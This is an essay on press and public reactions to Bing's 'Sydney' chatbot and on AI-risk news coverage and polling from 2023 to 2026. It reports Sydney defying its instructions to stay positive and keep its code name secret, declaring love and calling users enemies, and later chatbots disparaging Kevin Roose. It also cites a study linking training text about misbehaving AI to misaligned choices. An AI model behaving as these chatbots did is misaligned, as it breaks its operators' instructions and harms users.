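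The complaint predated the Bing chatbot. In June 2022 the Washington Post reported on the Google engineer Blake Lemoine and his conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) examined that article phrase by phrase and objected, for example, to the statement that the AI "was able to change Lemoine's mind", because it implied that the program had set out to do so.

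An even clearer example from the Bing coverage is a line that Willison picked out on 19 February from an Associated Press report, which said that Microsoft had declined further comment but that "Bing itself agreed to comment". The chatbot said that the agency should not sensationalise the issue. The line is funny, and perhaps O'Brien meant it to be. Read literally, it puts a program in the place of a company spokesperson, although Microsoft owed the public an answer.

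Some critics erred in the other direction. Pirate Wires described the chatbot as a program that searched through hundreds or thousands of human answers and summarised them. Bing's chatbot did search the web, but much of what it told Roose, including its declaration of love, was new text from a language model. A machine's words can also do harm even when people know it has no feelings. O'Brien said in the report GBH carried that a person could understand the basics of how the chatbot worked and still be deeply unsettled by it.

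People who worked on AI safety concluded instead that Microsoft had released a system it could not control. Connor Leahy, who ran the safety company Conjecture, told Time that Sydney was the kind of system he expected to become existentially dangerous. Others collected the incidents as evidence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* later cited one such list, by the researcher Evan Hubinger, as a source for reports that the chatbot called users enemies.

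Leahy's forecast went well beyond anything that happened in February 2023. The narrower point about control is much stronger, and it holds whether or not the chatbot had desires. Microsoft had instructed the model to be positive, avoid controversy and keep its code name secret, and within days the model had done the opposite of all three. Roose said the company was clearly surprised when he showed it his conversation. Microsoft quickly reduced the behaviour by shortening conversations, which limited the opportunities for trouble but didn't show that anyone had fixed the model.

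The critics and the safety researchers were mostly answering different questions. The critics were right that "it wants to be alive" was a bad way to report a hypothetical answer, and the researchers were right that Microsoft could not reliably predict what its product would write to the public.

In his column, Roose worried that the technology would learn to influence users, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways" (quoted in Krueger and Osler's *AI Gossip*, 2025). Roine and colleagues connect his conversation with later cases in which users became delusional after long exchanges with chatbots, and with lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT was to blame for users' suicides. Those cases are far more serious than anything that happened to Roose, and they make his worry seem more justified than it did to his critics in 2023.

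### Sydney in the training data of later models

Language models learn from web pages, and after February 2023 many web pages were about Sydney. Friends and readers began sending Roose screenshots of hostile answers about him from other companies' chatbots. Google's Gemini accused him of sensationalism. Meta's Llama 3 wrote several paragraphs criticising him, including a claim that he had manipulated Sydney, and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

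Krueger and Osler report that AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, thought the likely cause of the chatbots' hostility to Roose was that articles and discussions about Sydney had entered the training data. This is plausible, since the models had no connection with Bing and had to get the association from somewhere, but nobody has tested it by training a model without those pages. Krueger and Osler also say that people weren't accusing Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney, so the chatbots must have come up with those charges themselves. But Pirate Wires had accused him of "dark theatrics", so at least some of the hostility could have come from human writers.

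*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the broader idea that writing about badly behaved AI makes AI behave badly. The researchers trained models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected material. For some models, they first removed text about AI. On one set of test questions, drawn from textbooks, the model trained on the unfiltered text chose misaligned behaviour (broadly, behaviour that goes against what people intend) 40% of the time, compared with 22% for the model trained on the filtered text.

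Adding more stories of misbehaving AI, about 1% of the training text, had a smaller effect. The rate rose from 45% to 51% on questions drawn from articles and stayed at 40% on those from textbooks. Adding examples of well-behaved AI greatly reduced misalignment. The experiment makes it more plausible that reports about Sydney could influence later models. It doesn't show how much those reports contributed, because the filter removed AI discourse in general and Sydney was a small part of that.

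## Whether the coverage made AI risk mainstream news, from spring 2023 to now

British newspapers ran more than three times as many headlines about AI in February 2023, the month of the Bing reports, as in January. Roe and Perkins counted them by searching a news database for headlines with terms such as "ChatGPT", "artificial intelligence" and "Bard", Google's rival chatbot. They kept 671 from the first five months of the year.

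| Headlines in 2023 | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 7 | 21 | 19 | 21 | 29 |
| All outlets | 38 | 133 | 127 | 178 | 195 |

The Guardian's monthly output quadrupled while the total rose fivefold. (The study's conclusion gives the overall rise as threefold, which doesn't match its own counts.) The newspaper supplied 18% of the headlines in January and 15% in May, so it roughly kept pace as coverage grew across the British press. These figures give no evidence that it led the others.

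### What the Guardian's headlines emphasised

Roe and Perkins also sorted the headlines by theme. The Guardian warned of danger in 32% of its 97 headlines, compared with 38% for the other outlets together. It used 37% to explain the technology or report a new product, compared with 24% elsewhere. Only 5% were about something useful AI could do, compared with 15% elsewhere.

There are so few Guardian headlines that some of these gaps could be due to chance. A rough check is to divide each gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. The result is about 1.1 for warnings, about 2.5 for explanation, and between 2.5 and 3.5 for the shortage of positive headlines, depending on the version of the test. So the Guardian explained AI more than its rivals did and praised it less, but it may not have differed from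 them in how often it warned. Warnings made up half of the Daily Star's headlines and 47% of those in the Times, so alarm wasn't confined to the tabloids.

AI's negative capabilities were the subject of 14% of the Guardian's headlines and 11% of those elsewhere, a difference well within chance. Roe and Perkins took this as evidence that the Guardian leaned towards ethical issues, which would fit Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's 2018 findings on left-leaning newspapers. But the category also includes ordinary shortcomings, such as a chatbot failing a French philosophy exam.

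The danger theme is also broad, covering both a headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and another quoting Elon Musk on "annihilation". The 32% therefore doesn't measure how often the Guardian wrote about existential risk. The study also doesn't split its themes by month, so it can't be used to check whether warnings increased after the Bing chatbot's release.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, found far more Guardian headlines than Roe and Perkins did, with 54 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and about 266 in the six months after. They used a different database, searched for more product names and included December, but Roe and Perkins probably still missed many headlines. Roe and Perkins's percentages hold for the Guardian only if the headlines they missed resembled the ones they found.

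Sanguinetti and Palomo built an index of "AI anxiety", a feeling that news outlets convey when they present AI as alien and independent of the people who make it. They scored 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers on nine features, such as whether they presented AI as the actor, referred to the future or mentioned dangers. After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by 10.59% overall, driven by the regional newspapers, while The Guardian's score fell by 6.23%.

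That result suggests that ChatGPT did not make the Guardian more alarmist. The paper's headlines had the second-highest anxiety score of the ten newspapers over the whole year, so by this measure they were anxious before ChatGPT and slightly less so afterwards. But the measure is rough. The index treats readability as a sign of clickbait, so it scores easy-to-read headlines as more anxious, and its nine features are not very consistent with one another statistically. The starting sample of 54 Guardian headlines is also small.

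### More articles or more alarm

Ryazanov and colleagues studied full articles from 18 popular news sites, including the Guardian. Their sample averages 132 articles about AI a month in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 842 a month in the six months after. The rise is a little over sixfold, although the study's abstract gives it as tenfold. The true rise may be smaller still, because the researchers collected the articles through Google, which seems to favour recent pages.

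The share of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because the press was also writing more about AI, the number of such articles in the sample rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month, so roughly four-fifths of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage.

Articles also mentioned AI more often after the launch, about 12 times each instead of 9, so each article had more chances to include language about danger. This can't explain the whole change, because such language also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of the text in sentences about AI. Language of warning in particular became three times as common.

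The clearest change was in the source of the danger. The study's two readers judged it to be AI in about a third of the sentences they checked from before the launch. For sentences from after the launch, one reader put the figure at 64% and the other at 67.5%. Much of the shift came from particular misuses, including email fraud and cheating in exams, so the January story about schools counts as AI risk here. Vague threats, with no explanation of what AI might do, roughly doubled to between 28% and 30.5%.

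Sentences that described AI as thinking or speaking fell from 3.22% to 2.33% of the total, though critics of the Bing coverage might have expected such anthropomorphism to surge as well. The software looked for the term "AI" in that role, so it would not have counted a sentence about what Sydney wanted.

### Bing, the pause letter and the extinction statement

Several events in the six months after the launch could each have made the news more alarming. In March, more than a thousand people from universities, politics and the technology industry signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training certain AI systems. At the start of May, newspapers reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google and was warning of existential risk. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that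 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Ryazanov and colleagues compare one six-month average with another, so a single number covers Bing, the pause letter and Hinton. The 44.8% figure could result from danger language doubling for a fortnight after the letter and then dropping back, or from a gradual rise starting in December. The researchers therefore say that they don't establish causes. Separating the effects of the events would require weekly counts of danger language, and preferably a comparison with outlets that ignored one of the events.

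Monthly counts give a little evidence about what drove the volume of coverage. The big jump that Roe and Perkins found came in February, before the letter. In Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center likewise found that online coverage of ChatGPT really picked up in January and February, and that American television began running almost daily stories on chatbots at about the same time. So neither the letter nor Hinton can have started the increase. But Google also announced Bard in February, and BuzzFeed had said it would use ChatGPT to create content, so Bing can't explain all of that month's coverage.

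Much of this attention had little to do with risk. The business channel CNBC covered chatbots more than any other station the Tow Center examined, and business channels in general gave them more airtime than cable news did. Six months after the launch, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suggested that journalists were so interested partly because the tool had direct implications for their own work.

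The extinction statement, the most famous warning of the year, came too late for these studies. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting headlines on the day it appeared, and the other two samples ended a day later, so the three studies' figures for danger mostly describe earlier coverage.

### Existential risk before 2023

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that used the phrase "existential risk" in connection with AI, to see whether the topic was new to British newspapers. The search found about 200 in the British press between 2007 and early June 2023. That is about one a month across all newspapers, though the articles were not evenly spread and Nerlich gives no monthly figures. The search would have missed articles that wrote of extinction or the end of humanity without using the phrase.

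Nerlich's account includes several Guardian pieces on AI risk from before ChatGPT existed. In 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt argued in the newspaper that even unintelligent programs could become an existential risk if they ran on a large enough scale. In 2016 the Guardian interviewed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared humanity facing an explosion of machine intelligence to small children playing with a bomb. In 2020 it wrote about Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, who thought AI that did not share human goals was more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe.

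Guardian readers could have read about AI risk years earlier, but only occasionally, and usually in connection with a philosopher, a physicist or Elon Musk. Nerlich writes that by the end of May 2023 it had become "a major talking point". The heads of the companies building the technology were now among those giving warnings, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak felt obliged to reply that the government was looking at the matter carefully. Their warnings and his reply would have been news regardless of what the papers had printed about Bing in February.

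The earlier coverage may still have contributed. Stephen Hawking and three other prominent scientists had warned about highly intelligent machines in the Independent in 2014, and Musk had repeatedly called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, but those warnings drew nothing like the reaction of 2023. By then, millions of people had tried ChatGPT and many more had read about it. This plausibly made them readier to take the warnings seriously, but that cannot be tested with Nerlich's survey or the headline counts.

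### What the public made of it

Since 2016, the polling company YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI, and 7% did in February 2022. By mid-2023, 17% did, and AI was the only threat on the list whose share had risen since the previous survey. More people still chose nuclear war (55%) and climate change (38%).

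This is the comparison with opinion polls that Roe and Perkins had called for, and the timing fits agenda-setting theory. But it is another before-and-after comparison, with 15 months between the surveys, and some of the people who changed their minds may have been reacting to ChatGPT itself rather than to the coverage. Respondents ranked AI higher among possible disasters, but they had not become more pessimistic overall. The share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten.

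Poll results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes earlier work in which it asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. A reporter could have accurately cited either figure, giving readers very different impressions of public fear.

In spring 2023, YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind when the subject of AI came up. Only 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of everyday effects such as those on jobs. YouGov repeated the question that autumn in *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, as Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and the press again published many warnings. After six months of talk about extinction, the figures had barely changed, at 18% and 50%.

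A more direct test comes from the Netherlands. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, surveyed the same people several times during 2023 and collected 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October. They estimated how much ChatGPT news each person had seen by multiplying the number of days a week the person used each news outlet by the number of these articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey, then adding up the results for all outlets.

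People who saw more of the coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. With other characteristics held equal, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of people with fairly high exposure would learn of it between one survey and the next, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But the tone of the coverage made no detectable difference to whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and heavier exposure to strongly worded coverage did not make them expect a bigger effect on society. On a seven-point scale from worse to better, the average answer was 3.58 in the first survey and 3.59 in the last.

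This is some of the best evidence on the question because it connects particular people to particular news. It fits the weaker version of agenda-setting, in which the news makes people aware of a subject without shaping their opinion of it. But the Dutch press was fairly calm about ChatGPT, and negative sentences became less common during the year, so the study can't show what alarming coverage would do. It also relied on people's own reports of their usual reading, which are a rough guide to the articles they saw.

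### Whether the attention lasted

In the Dutch newspapers, attention to ChatGPT rose during the first part of 2023, then declined slowly and slightly until October, when the data end. None of these content analyses covers later news, so they don't show whether newspapers kept writing about AI risk as often as they did in spring 2023. YouGov's remark about the autumn summit suggests that warnings of extinction returned when an event gave reporters a reason to print them.

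Surveys show more public worry about AI in 2026 than in 2023. Britain's official statistics agency, ONS (2026), found in June 2026 that 38% of adults in Great Britain thought AI brought more risks than benefits, up from 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024. Only 13% thought the opposite. Undecided people making up their minds can explain only part of the increase since August 2024, because the share answering "don't know" fell by five points while the share seeing more risks rose by thirteen.

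It is hard to credit the coverage of ChatGPT's launch or of Bing with the rise, because opinion was flat for most of a year after the ONS began asking, and the rise came at least 18 months after Roose's conversation. The ONS series starts too late to show any jump in spring 2023. By June 2026, two-thirds of adults said they had knowingly used AI in the past year, so many were probably judging from experience as well as from the news.

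In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. This figure isn't comparable with the 17% from 2023, because the earlier poll asked people to choose the likeliest causes of extinction. Someone "somewhat concerned" about AI could still choose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. YouGov repeated the 2023 question in January 2025, when two-thirds of people chose nuclear war. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, Shawcroft's account of the results for an anti-nuclear campaign group, doesn't give the figure for AI.

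Newspapers were covering most of the harms that people now expect in their own lives before ChatGPT launched. In the ONS survey, 81% worried that AI makes it hard to tell whether news is fake, 77% worried about the use of their personal data without consent, and 63% worried about cybercrime. Nguyen and Hekman had searched for much the same risks in articles going back to 2010. People also worry about jobs, especially younger people, and almost half of adults under 50 think that AI could put theirs at risk.

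AI is not yet one of the public's main concerns, which is the test in agenda-setting theory. The ONS also asked people to name the important issues facing the country. Majorities chose eight issues, from the cost of living to housing, but not AI.
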